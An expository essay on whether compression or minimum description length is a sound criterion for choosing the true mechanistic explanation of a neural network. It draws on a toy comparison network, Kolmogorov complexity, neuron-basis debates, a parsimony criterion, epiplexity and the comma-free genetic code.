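# Is compression a good criterion for choosing the true mechanistic explanation?

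## Mechanistic explanations, description length and the question

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its developers choose the layout and the training procedure, and training sets the numbers, often billions, that the operations use. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network adds two numbers or completes a sentence, so researchers have to recover them. They break the network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls these three stages decomposition, description and validation.

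A mechanistic explanation describes which internal steps produce a behaviour and where in the network they happen. Often more than one explanation fits the evidence, and researchers then tend to choose the shortest one that still reproduces what the network does. This habit comes from Occam's razor, and its mathematical form comes from the theory of data compression. But the shortest explanation may not describe the steps the network really takes, which matters to anyone who wants to use it to argue that an AI system is safe.

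### A network small enough to read

A toy network adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, takes four binary digits, x₁ to x₄, and checks whether x₁ equals x₂ and whether x₃ equals x₄. If both pairs match, or neither does, the output is 0, meaning "yes, the comparisons agree". If only one pair matches, the output is positive, meaning "no".

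The weights are the fixed numbers by which the network multiplies the values passing through it. This one has 36. The activations are the passing values themselves, and they change with every input. Four units make up the first layer. They compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, and each unit replaces a negative result with zero, so the input 1, 0, 1, 1 produces the activations 1, 0, 0, 0. Write *a* for the sum of the first two activations and *b* for the sum of the other two. Then *a* is 0 when x₁ and x₂ match and 1 when they differ, and *b* does the same for x₃ and x₄. The remaining layers compute

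output = max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)).

This equals 0 when both pairs match, 0.01 when exactly one pair differs, and 0 again when both differ, because the quantity inside the brackets is then −1.98.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In this network, "x₁ and x₂ differ" is a feature represented by two units, one that responds only to the input (1, 0) and one that responds only to (0, 1). In large networks, a feature is often represented as a direction in activation space. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour, such as the two units and their connections that compare x₁ with x₂. Some writers also require a circuit to be intelligible. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), for example, defines a circuit as a subgraph that implements an algorithm a human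 can understand.

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network and seeing what changes. Forcing the first two units to zero on the input 1, 0, 1, 1 moves the output from 0.01 to 0. The network now behaves as if x₁ and x₂ always matched, which is what the proposed circuit predicts. In language models, the replacement values often come from another prompt. Sharkey and colleagues describe copying activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy into a run about the capital of France to see whether the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

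### Same outputs, different steps

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is mechanistically faithful if its steps match the network's internal steps, even when someone intervenes on them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make nearly the same distinction using the term "explanatory faithfulness", which they measure by how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer.

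An explanation of the toy network can predict every output and still be wrong about the mechanism. One such explanation is that the network counts the 1s in the input and outputs 0 if the count is even. This rule is right on all sixteen possible inputs. But the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both produce four zeros in the first layer, and everything later depends only on that layer, so no later part of the network can distinguish a count of zero from a count of two. Another explanation is that the network compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then checks whether those comparisons agree. It is also right on all sixteen inputs, and it is exactly as long as the true explanation. The same pair of inputs rules it out, since x₁ matches x₃ in the first but not in the second. Checking the first layer's values on these two inputs is therefore enough to reject both explanations, which observing outputs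 could never do.

Trained networks show the same gap. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained thirty recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All thirty reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in each network. A set qualified if replacing its activations with those from a different input made the output follow that other input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. An explanation of a two-unit network would predict every output of the four-unit network but misdescribe its mechanism.

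He and colleagues also constructed a sharper case in which a recurrent network and a simple feed-forward chain have identical input-output statistics at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Readings from one interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The gap matters in practice because much current work interprets a stand-in for the network. A transcoder, for example, is a second network trained to reproduce what one layer of the original does, with only a few parts active at a time so that people can read them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), following the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, warns that a transcoder may predict the original's output accurately by using shortcuts or memorised cases. One remedy is to penalise the stand-in when small changes in the input affect its output differently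 from the original's. This brings the two mechanisms closer but doesn't guarantee that they match. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the field treats mechanisms as equally faithful when their outputs match in tests, even if the readable parts of the stand-in correspond to nothing in the original.

### Length in bits

Explanations can be compared by description length, which is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a stated code. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) begins with a binary string made of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. Copying it out takes 10,000 bits. A 43-character program that prints 0001 in a loop takes 344 bits at eight bits per character.

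Suppose now that noise has flipped 20 of the digits. The program alone no longer yields the string, and whoever wants the string back needs a list of corrections as well. Pointing to one position among 10,000 takes 14 bits, so 20 positions plus a count of how many follow come to 294 bits. The full message has two parts, and its length is

L(H) + L(D given H),

where L(H) is the bits for the hypothesis and L(D given H) is the bits for whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained in the data. This is a two-part code. Minimum description length (MDL) is the rule of choosing the hypothesis that makes the sum smallest.

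| Hypothesis | L(H) | L(D given H) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; copy the string out | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Every digit is 0 | 328 | about 8,100 | about 8,400 |
| 0001 repeats | 344 | 294 | 638 |
| 0001 repeats, with all 20 exceptions written into the program | 1,944 | 0 | 1,944 |

"Every digit is 0" is the shortest real hypothesis in the table, but it does badly because even an economical code needs some 8,100 bits to specify where the 1s fall. The last hypothesis accounts for every digit, but it doesn't give the shortest total either, because it uses ten characters of program, or 80 bits, to record each accidental exception. Grünwald makes the same point with curves. A polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass through any *n* points, but it usually predicts new points terribly. A straight line may be too crude, and MDL selects something between the two. Where a hypothesis assigns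 probabilities to data, L(D given H) equals −log₂ P(D given H), so data that are less probable under the hypothesis take more bits to encode.

Grünwald notes that a hypothesis can have a long description in one code and a short one in another, a problem that needs separate treatment. He also notes that MDL has a clear meaning whether or not any underlying truth exists. MDL is a rule for choosing between hypotheses, and its definition does not mention truth.

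Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the two-part code to networks. They treat what the network computes as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. L(H) is then the complexity of the explanation, and the remainder is the length of the corrections needed to make the explanation match the network. A good hypothesis should ignore noise, such as the flipped digits in the example, but a network's definition contains none. So instead of minimising the sum, as ordinary MDL does, they fix how much error they will tolerate and minimise complexity within that limit: "among all faithful compositional explanations, prefer the most concise." "Compositional" here means that the parts of the explanation, put together, give the whole. They also require the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers, because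 matching the final output alone would ensure only behavioural faithfulness.

### Nothing is hidden

There is no noise because a researcher choosing between explanations of a network has the entire system in a file, exact to the last digit, whereas an astronomer choosing between theories of planetary motion is unsure what is out there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researcher to a physicist who knows every particle perfectly and can move each one at will. Geiger and colleagues add that only the amount of computation required limits what an experimenter can observe or change.

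The doubt is therefore about which coarser description is right. Nobody disputes the toy network's 36 weights, but whether to describe it as comparing pairs or counting 1s depends on which units to group together and which differences between them to ignore. In other sciences, people use simplicity to guess at things they cannot observe. Much less of this guessing is needed here because the weights can be inspected. Some is still needed because a language model has far more possible inputs than anyone can run, so a coarse description can only be tested on a sample of them.

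"The network" could also refer to at least four objects that we might compress, and a short description of one need not yield a short description of another.

The input-output behaviour of the toy network is a table of sixteen rows, which the rule "0 if the number of 1s is even" compresses to one line. A crude equivalent in real networks is to sort inputs into clusters and represent each cluster by a typical member. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, accept that this is compression but deny that it is a causal explanation.

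Activations compress differently. The toy model's first layer produces nine activation patterns across the sixteen inputs, but two bits per input, one for each pair, are enough to preserve everything the output depends on. For large models, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. One variant, the MDL-SAE, measures the length of this description in bits instead of counting the entries used, as an ordinary SAE does.

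Weights are a third object to describe. The sixteen weights in the toy network's first layer consist of one two-by-two block, used twice, and zeros elsewhere. Parameter decomposition looks for this kind of structure in trained networks by splitting the weights into components so that only a few are needed on any input. An SAE decomposes activations instead. Sharkey and colleagues stress that activations pass through the mechanisms, while the weights and the network's nonlinear steps together implement them.

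The last thing an explanation can compress is the computation on a forward pass, meaning one run from input to output. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0 the toy model's first layer produces only zeros, so the 20 multiplications that follow contribute nothing, and a short account of that run can leave them out. A compact proof compresses computation across many runs. It is a formal guarantee about a network's performance that takes less computation to check than running the network on every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat how little computation the check takes as a measure of how simple the underlying explanation is.

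The counting rule compresses the sixteen-row table the most and does not compress the weights at all. "The shortest explanation" is therefore only meaningful once we specify what is being explained.

### What would make an explanation true

Researchers who speak of the true mechanism can mean at least three different things.

The "true" explanation may mean the steps that somebody planted in the network. If people write a network's weights by hand, or compile a known program into them, an answer key exists. The toy network has one, and so does the testbed in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), where the experimenters knew the model's real features and could score interpretability tools against them. A transcoder reproduced its target with a normalised squared error of 0.01, and an SAE with an error of 0.038. The vectors they recovered had average cosine similarities of 0.709 and 0.465 with the real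 ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A tool can therefore reproduce the output with an error of one per cent and still recover features that differ considerably from the planted ones. Measuring this difference requires an answer key, which the trained models that people worry about don't have.

Others mean a description that survives every relevant intervention. Geiger and colleagues give this an exact form. Let L be the network, H the simpler model offered as its explanation, τ a translation from states of L to states of H, and ω a translation from interventions on L to interventions on H. The explanation holds if

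τ(Run(L with intervention *i*)) = Run(H with intervention ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* in the permitted set. In words: disturb the network, run it and translate the result, and you get what you would have got by making the corresponding disturbance in the simple model. The pair-comparing account of the toy passes. Overwrite its first two units with the activations they have when x₁ and x₂ differ, and the output changes as the account predicts, whatever x₁ and x₂ really are.

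However, whether the account holds depends on which interventions we choose to count as "relevant". If we force the first unit to 300, a value no input produces, while the second stays at 0 and x₃ and x₄ differ, the account predicts an output of 0, because both pairs now count as different, but the network gives 1.01. Geiger and colleagues avoid such failures by making the reasonable choice to confine this kind of abstraction to interventions that stay within what the network does on real inputs.

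No one can perform every intervention either, even within a sensible set. He and colleagues work out what a finite number of interventions can settle. A claim about a mechanism can be certified if and only if the information distance D* between that mechanism and the nearest one that would make the claim false is positive. Certifying it with error probability α then takes at least log(1/α)/D* interventions on average. They certified 220 of 223 claims in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Many of these claims were about the size of a circuit, such as that three or fewer components suffice, which is much less than a full explanation.

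In the loosest sense, whether an explanation is true depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's starting concepts and goals, so someone who plans a crude intervention can accept a coarser account than someone who must guarantee performance. By that standard, the counting rule is a good explanation for someone who only needs to predict the toy's outputs, but it fails by the other two standards. Researchers disagree about whether a network has a single true explanation even when one sense is fixed. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues in an appendix that it does.

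### Why anyone wants brevity

A complete, true explanation of any network's output is always available, but it is not useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation", meaning the full trace of the computation on a given input, with every multiplication and sum. The trace is causal, since each line produces the next. It is also exact, and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives that output. For the toy network it contains 36 multiplications per input, or 576 for all sixteen. For a model with billions of weights it runs to billions of lines for every word of text. It treats each input separately and does not predict the output for new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that it is a valid explanation but a bad one, chiefly because it compresses nothing.

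The argument shows that understanding requires compression. It doesn't support the idea that compression indicates truth, because the trace is useless even though nothing in it is false. Compression doesn't guarantee understanding either, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the document inside it but no easier to follow. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they nevertheless list simplicity among the virtues that are "reliable indicators of truth". This substantive claim about networks and the explanations people propose for them could be wrong.

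The question is whether, among explanations that are about equally faithful, the shorter is more likely to be true. The answer depends heavily on what "equally faithful" means. If two explanations match the network only in their outputs, length is the only basis for choosing between them. In the toy network, choosing by length gives the wrong answer, because the counting rule is shorter, at least in English, than the account of the paired comparisons. If two explanations both match the network under every relevant intervention, both are already true in that sense, and the shorter is merely more convenient. Real cases fall in between. Researchers try some interventions on some inputs, then choose the shortest of the explanations that survive. The toy network proves that this procedure can go wrong, but it gives no estimate of how often.

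## How the length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in

In English, the toy network's counting rule is a shorter explanation than the paired comparisons, but the paired comparisons might be shorter in a language with a single symbol for "these two digits match". Anyone who prefers the shorter explanation therefore has to show that it isn't shorter only because of the language chosen.

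Algorithmic information theory offers the standard reassurance. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then halts:

K_U(*x*) = min { length of *p* : U(*p*) = *x* }.

U is a universal language, meaning one in which a programmer can write any computation, such as Python or LISP. The definition seems to depend entirely on U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant *c* such that

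|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every object *x*.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in the language U. Putting it in front of the shortest V program for *x* gives a U program that prints *x*. This program is longer than the V program only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every *x*. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's guess that complexities measured in different reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be practically the same in any of them.

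A few hundred bits are negligible next to the length of a novel, but they can decide which of two short explanations is shorter. Suppose one explanation is shorter than another by *g* bits in U. Moving to V can lengthen the first by up to *c* bits and shorten the second by up to *c*, so the first is guaranteed to stay shorter only if *g* is greater than 2*c*. If *c* is in the hundreds, a lead of a few dozen bits could be reversed. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to LISP and Python and notes that the constant may be large, though it becomes irrelevant for long enough strings. A network with billions of weights is a very long string, but the explanations people compare are often only a few lines long.

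Grünwald points out that for small data samples, the hypothesis with the shortest program may depend on arbitrary details of a programming language's syntax. He adds that no program can find the shortest program for every dataset. People who use minimum description length (MDL) in practice therefore choose weaker languages in which they can compute the shortest description, and they base the choice partly on what they already know about the problem.

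### Two circuits for one switch

A switch with three binary inputs shows how a ranking can reverse. It outputs *a* when *s* is 1 and *b* when *s* is 0. One circuit for it checks whether *a* and *b* differ and, if they do and *s* is 1, flips *b*. With XOR, the gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, this is

*b* XOR (*s* AND (*a* XOR *b*)).

Another circuit lets *a* through when *s* is 1, lets *b* through when *s* is 0, and merges the results:

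(*s* AND *a*) OR ((NOT *s*) AND *b*).

In a language that has only AND, OR and NOT, XOR takes four gates, because *p* XOR *q* becomes (*p* OR *q*) AND NOT (*p* AND *q*).

| Language | Circuit that flips *b* | Circuit that merges |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT and XOR | 3 gates | 4 gates |
| AND, OR and NOT | 9 gates | 4 gates |
| AND, OR and NOT, with definitions | 7 gates | 4 gates |

In the last row, the writer can define XOR once, which adds four gates to the description, and then use it like any other gate. The definition plays the role of the constant in the invariance theorem. It would add little to the description of a circuit with a thousand XORs, because it would still be written only once, but here it is longer than the difference in length between the candidates.

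Both circuits give the correct output for all eight inputs, but they are different mechanisms, because only the first has a gate that computes whether *a* and *b* differ. A researcher who chooses the shorter circuit in effect chooses the mechanism when choosing the list of gates.

A code length can serve as a prior probability, with each extra bit halving the probability of a hypothesis. At eight bits per gate, the odds are 256 to 1 for the flipping circuit in the first language, and about 17 million to 1 for the merging circuit in the language with definitions. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) argues that such differences stop mattering, because after a finite number of steps evidence overrides any prior that comes from the choice of language. But this only works if the hypotheses predict different evidence. The two circuits always produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so observing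 inputs and outputs doesn't change the odds.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the problem in ordinary words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds that nobody will have examined by that date.

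Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", we define "grue" as "green if examined before a certain date and blue if not", and "bleen" as "blue if examined before that date and green if not". But a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date and bleen if not", which contains a date too. Goodman thought that we rightly prefer "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions, not because its definition is shorter.

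Unlike the jeweller, someone who suspects that a network computes "grue" can test this by giving it an input with a later date, though they have to think of trying such an input.

### Neurons as a vocabulary

For a neural network, choosing a language largely means choosing a basis, the set of axes used to describe the activations. If a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 0 on some input, one unit is active in the language of neurons. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same state becomes 2.1 and 2.1, so two units are active. On another input, both neurons have an activation of 2.1, and the rotated axes give the shorter description. The length of an explanation that lists active units therefore depends on the axes.

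For years most researchers thought that neurons were the wrong axes for describing what a network computes. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was the most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to find better axes.

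In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this was a mistake, and one he had made in some of his own earlier work. He attributes the confusing neurons in the image model to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. For language models, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them "poles". From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

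These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. He describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron has two jobs if classified by spelling, but perhaps only one if classified by topic. He thinks the count matters little compared with why things share a neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) try to avoid the problem by sorting a neuron's firings by what they do in the surrounding circuit. They find that most neurons in another open model have a single function, or one that far outweighs the rest. They also gave a second model short written descriptions of neurons, and with these it was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that made a neuron fire.

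*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) changes the vocabulary more openly, describing a neuron by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" to the output in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. A description that is long in terms of inputs can therefore be one word in terms of outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which is consistent with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

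Neurons are a better-justified basis than arbitrary axes because the network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, so rotating the axes before that step would change what the network computes. Neurons are also already part of the network, whereas a learned dictionary is an extra object whose length should count toward the length of the translation. The dictionary may also bring little benefit, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs and traced circuits in them directly.

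But short descriptions of single neurons don't necessarily add up to a short explanation. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied on each pass, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Identifying those 286,000 among the largest model's 1.3 million neurons would take about a million bits per token, even in an efficient code. Explaining one narrow behaviour should take far fewer bits, so this figure doesn't show how long an explanation of an individual circuit would be.

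Another objection, from the blogger testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that results like Goodfire's depend on the prompts researchers study, while interpretability is also meant to help anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. The evidence from 2026 makes it reasonable to describe parts of a network in terms of neurons. It doesn't establish that the shortest explanation of the whole network would be in those terms, or that the shortest explanation would be true.

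### The parsimony criterion

Gauderis and colleagues try to separate the part of an explanation's length that depends on the reader from the part that doesn't. They write the length as a sum:

L = L_rep + L_int.

Representation complexity, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to write down the model's parts and the connections between them. Interpretation complexity, L_int, is the number of bits needed to say what those parts mean in human terms, and it varies with the reader's concepts and goals. Their sum is an upper bound on the length of the explanation, because anyone who has the parts, the connections and the rule for translating them into human terms can work out the explanation.

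A refinement splits the same model into different parts without changing its function. It is compressive if it doesn't increase L_rep. A compressive refinement can still make things worse, for instance by replacing parts that line up simply with human concepts by fewer, stranger ones. The parsimony criterion states when it helps. The new explanation is at least as short as the old one if and only if

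decrease in L_rep ≥ increase in L_int.

Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a small model that classifies animals and their colours from 64 input features. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram. The model drawn as a single box has 256 weights and three diagram elements, which take 2,096 bits. Splitting it into an animal part and a colour part that share a bottleneck leaves 208 weights but needs ten elements, for a total of 1,824 bits. Cutting the wire from the bottleneck to the colour part removes eight more weights and one element, which brings the total to 1,744. The cut saves 80 bits, so it would fail the criterion if the new parts took 100 more bits to explain. Gauderis and colleagues judge that it makes the parts no harder to interpret, since colour no longer depends on the animal pathway.

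They call L_rep the objective part of the cost, but it also depends on the code. If we store each weight in 2 bits instead of 8 and leave everything else alone, one of the comparisons reverses:

| Decomposition | 8 bits per weight | 2 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided box | 2,096 | 560 |
| Two parts sharing a bottleneck | 1,824 | 576 |
| Colour part cut free | 1,744 | 544 |

Gauderis and colleagues say that the constants matter less than the direction of the inequality. This is right for the last step, which removes both weights and wiring and so saves bits however many each takes. The first step replaces 48 weights with seven boxes and wires, and whether this saves bits depends entirely on how many bits each weight, box and wire takes.

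Most current methods reduce L_rep and leave L_int alone, because restructuring a model is easier than measuring how well people understand it. According to Gauderis and colleagues, compression always satisfies the criterion if the code is "comonotonic" with human understanding, meaning that whenever the code gives one version of the model a description no longer than another's, people find that version at least as easy to interpret. Under that condition, reducing L_rep cannot increase L_int.

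The guarantee is valid, but it assumes most of what we wanted to know. The code must agree with human understanding on every pair of models it might compare. A thousand candidate decompositions form 499,500 pairs, and checking them would require a measure of interpretability. The guarantee was attractive because we lacked such a measure. The condition is also stricter than the criterion, which allows L_int to rise as long as the saving is at least as large. Gauderis and colleagues state that the code in their example is not comonotonic.

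The weak principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, might make such a code plausible. It holds, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system if the knowledge behind that behaviour isn't too complex. The intuition is that a network that performs well has found regularities in its task, often the same ones people use to think about it. If so, a code that gives short descriptions to sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical models will tend to favour understandable ones.

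Gauderis and colleagues respond to doubts about explanatory optimism by pointing out that none of their formal results assumes this conjecture is true. A comonotonic code only makes compressibility track interpretability. If a model's parts have no simpler interpretation, no compressive refinement will succeed, and that failure is informative. Readers who don't believe in explanatory optimism can treat it as a hope, and if it is wrong, they will have an inefficient code.

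This answers the charge of circularity in the theorem, but it doesn't help someone who has written down a code and cannot tell whether it is comonotonic. If the code only reflects a guess about what people find easy, the bit count can fall while the parts become harder to understand. Even if the code matched human understanding perfectly, the easiest explanation might not be the true one. If a researcher treats the switch from the earlier example as one sealed part, both circuits are valid refinements of it. A comonotonic code would select whichever circuit people find easier, but the switch might contain the other one.

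### Readers with limited computing power

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't depend on how long a program runs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from the rules of a game and a simple training algorithm, without human data. A program containing the rules, the algorithm and the random seeds could print AlphaZero's weights by training it again. That program would probably be far shorter than the weights, but we would learn nothing from it about how the trained network chooses a move.

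Finzi and colleagues restrict the competition to programs that finish within a time limit T. Among these, they take the program P* that minimises the two-part code for the data X:

P* = argmin { length of P + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }.

The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, which measures the structure that an observer with this much computing power can find. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what that observer cannot predict.

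The shortest description an observer can find for a string can depend on how much time the observer has to compute. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed of *k* bits into a much longer string of *n* bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time can describe the string in about *k* bits by giving the generator and the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length, the string's time-bounded entropy is nearly *n* bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. To that observer, the string looks like noise with almost no structure. If part of a network behaved like this, a short and true explanation could exist that no feasible search would find.

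Limited observers can also find more structure than the generating process contains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, and patterns such as "gliders" emerge and move across the grid. An observer who can run the full simulation needs only the rules, but one who can't does better with a catalogue of the moving objects and their behavior, which is a longer program but runs faster. Describing a language model by its features and circuits is like using the catalogue, and the weights correspond to the rules. On this view, a good explanation may have to be longer than the shortest one for its reader to be able to use it.

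*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) groups epiplexity with predictive V-information. Both measures depend on the observer's modelling power, and under predictive V-information, computation can create usable information. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that epiplexity models human readers better than standard complexity does, and in a later summary they ask whether what counts as interpretable depends on the observer's computing capacity.

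Epiplexity still depends on language, because the length of P* depends on the machine that runs it. It also depends on the choice of time limit T. Finzi and colleagues designed it for choosing training data, not for choosing between explanations, and a time limit on a program only roughly approximates what a person can follow. Epiplexity is also hard to measure. One method trains a network on the data and takes the area under its loss curve above the final loss. A more rigorous one adds up the differences between a teacher network and a student that learns from it. The first usually gives larger values, though the two correlate. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that training a network directly on epiplexity would require a low-compute signal for each batch, which neither method naturally provides.

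## What statistics says about simplicity and truth

Once people agree on a language, they can work out which of two explanations is shorter, but not whether the shorter one is more likely to be true. In the early years of molecular biology, a very short explanation turned out to be false.

### Twenty amino acids from one assumption

By the mid-1950s, biologists suspected that a chain built from four chemical letters specifies the order of amino acids in a protein. Proteins use about twenty kinds of amino acid. Pairs of letters give 16 combinations, which is too few, and triplets give 64, which seemed too many. In *Comma-less Codes* (1956), Crick, Griffith and Orgel looked for a reason cells would use only twenty of the 64 triplets. They published the idea more widely in 1957.

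A chain of letters has no punctuation, so a cell could start reading at the wrong letter and get the wrong triplets. Crick and colleagues supposed that some triplets stand for amino acids, that the rest mean nothing, and that a meaningful message read out of step contains only meaningless triplets. Under this assumption AAA cannot stand for anything, because AAAAAA looks the same from every starting point. The same goes for the other three triplets with a single repeated letter. The remaining 60 fall into groups of three rotations, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. If ABC has a meaning, the message ABCABC contains BCA and CAB out of step, so those two must be meaningless. Each group can therefore supply only one amino acid:

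(64 − 4) / 3 = 20.

Crick and colleagues counted the same triplets by adding the 12 with a repeated letter to the 8 without. *A role for circular code properties in translation* (Giannerini, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) uses the shorter calculation for a related family of codes.

Searls (2010), in *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, calls the theory "immensely appealing" and wrong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave a cell extract RNA containing only the letter U, and it produced a chain of the amino acid phenylalanine. UUU was one of the four triplets the theory had ruled out. The real code uses 61 triplets for amino acids and three as stop signals, so most amino acids have several triplets. The theory excluded this redundancy as waste, but cells benefit from it. According to *Evolution and multilevel optimization of the genetic code* (2007), most single-letter mutations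 would produce nonsense in a comma-free code, while only about one in twenty produces a new stop signal in the real one.

The evidence for the comma-free code was always weak. Matching one whole number between 1 and 64 provides at most six bits of evidence, and biologists already had the number 20 in mind when they proposed their theories. An earlier code by the physicist George Gamow also allowed exactly 20 amino acids, and it was wrong too. If several people try several constraints until one gives 20, the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Crick and colleagues wrote only that the result might conceivably have some biological importance and that it made "a nice problem".

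### Two penalties for complexity

One case cannot show how often simple explanations are false, but statisticians have a more general theory called model selection. A model here is a family of probability distributions with adjustable parameters, such as all straight lines plus random noise. A larger family always fits the data at least as well as a smaller one inside it, so choosing by fit alone will never favor the smaller one.

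Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, centre their overview on two rules that charge for extra parameters, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2ℓ + 2*k*

BIC = −2ℓ + *k* ln *n*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of observations, and ℓ is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting member of the family gives to the data. The criterion selects the model with the lowest score.

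Suppose there are 1,000 observations and one extra parameter raises the log-likelihood by 2.5. The first term falls by 5 under both rules. AIC adds a penalty of 2 for the parameter, so the score falls by 3 and the parameter is kept. BIC adds a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so the score rises by about 1.9 and the parameter is left out.

BIC is close to the two-part code. Grünwald explains that Jorma Rissanen, the main originator of MDL, used a code in 1978 whose length for large samples is

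−log P(data) + (*k*/2) log *n*,

which is half the BIC score. The second term is roughly the cost of writing the parameters down. A thousand observations pin a parameter down to a precision of about 1/√1,000, and stating a number to that precision takes about five bits. The extra parameter in the example shortens the description of the data by 3.6 bits, so it doesn't pay for itself.

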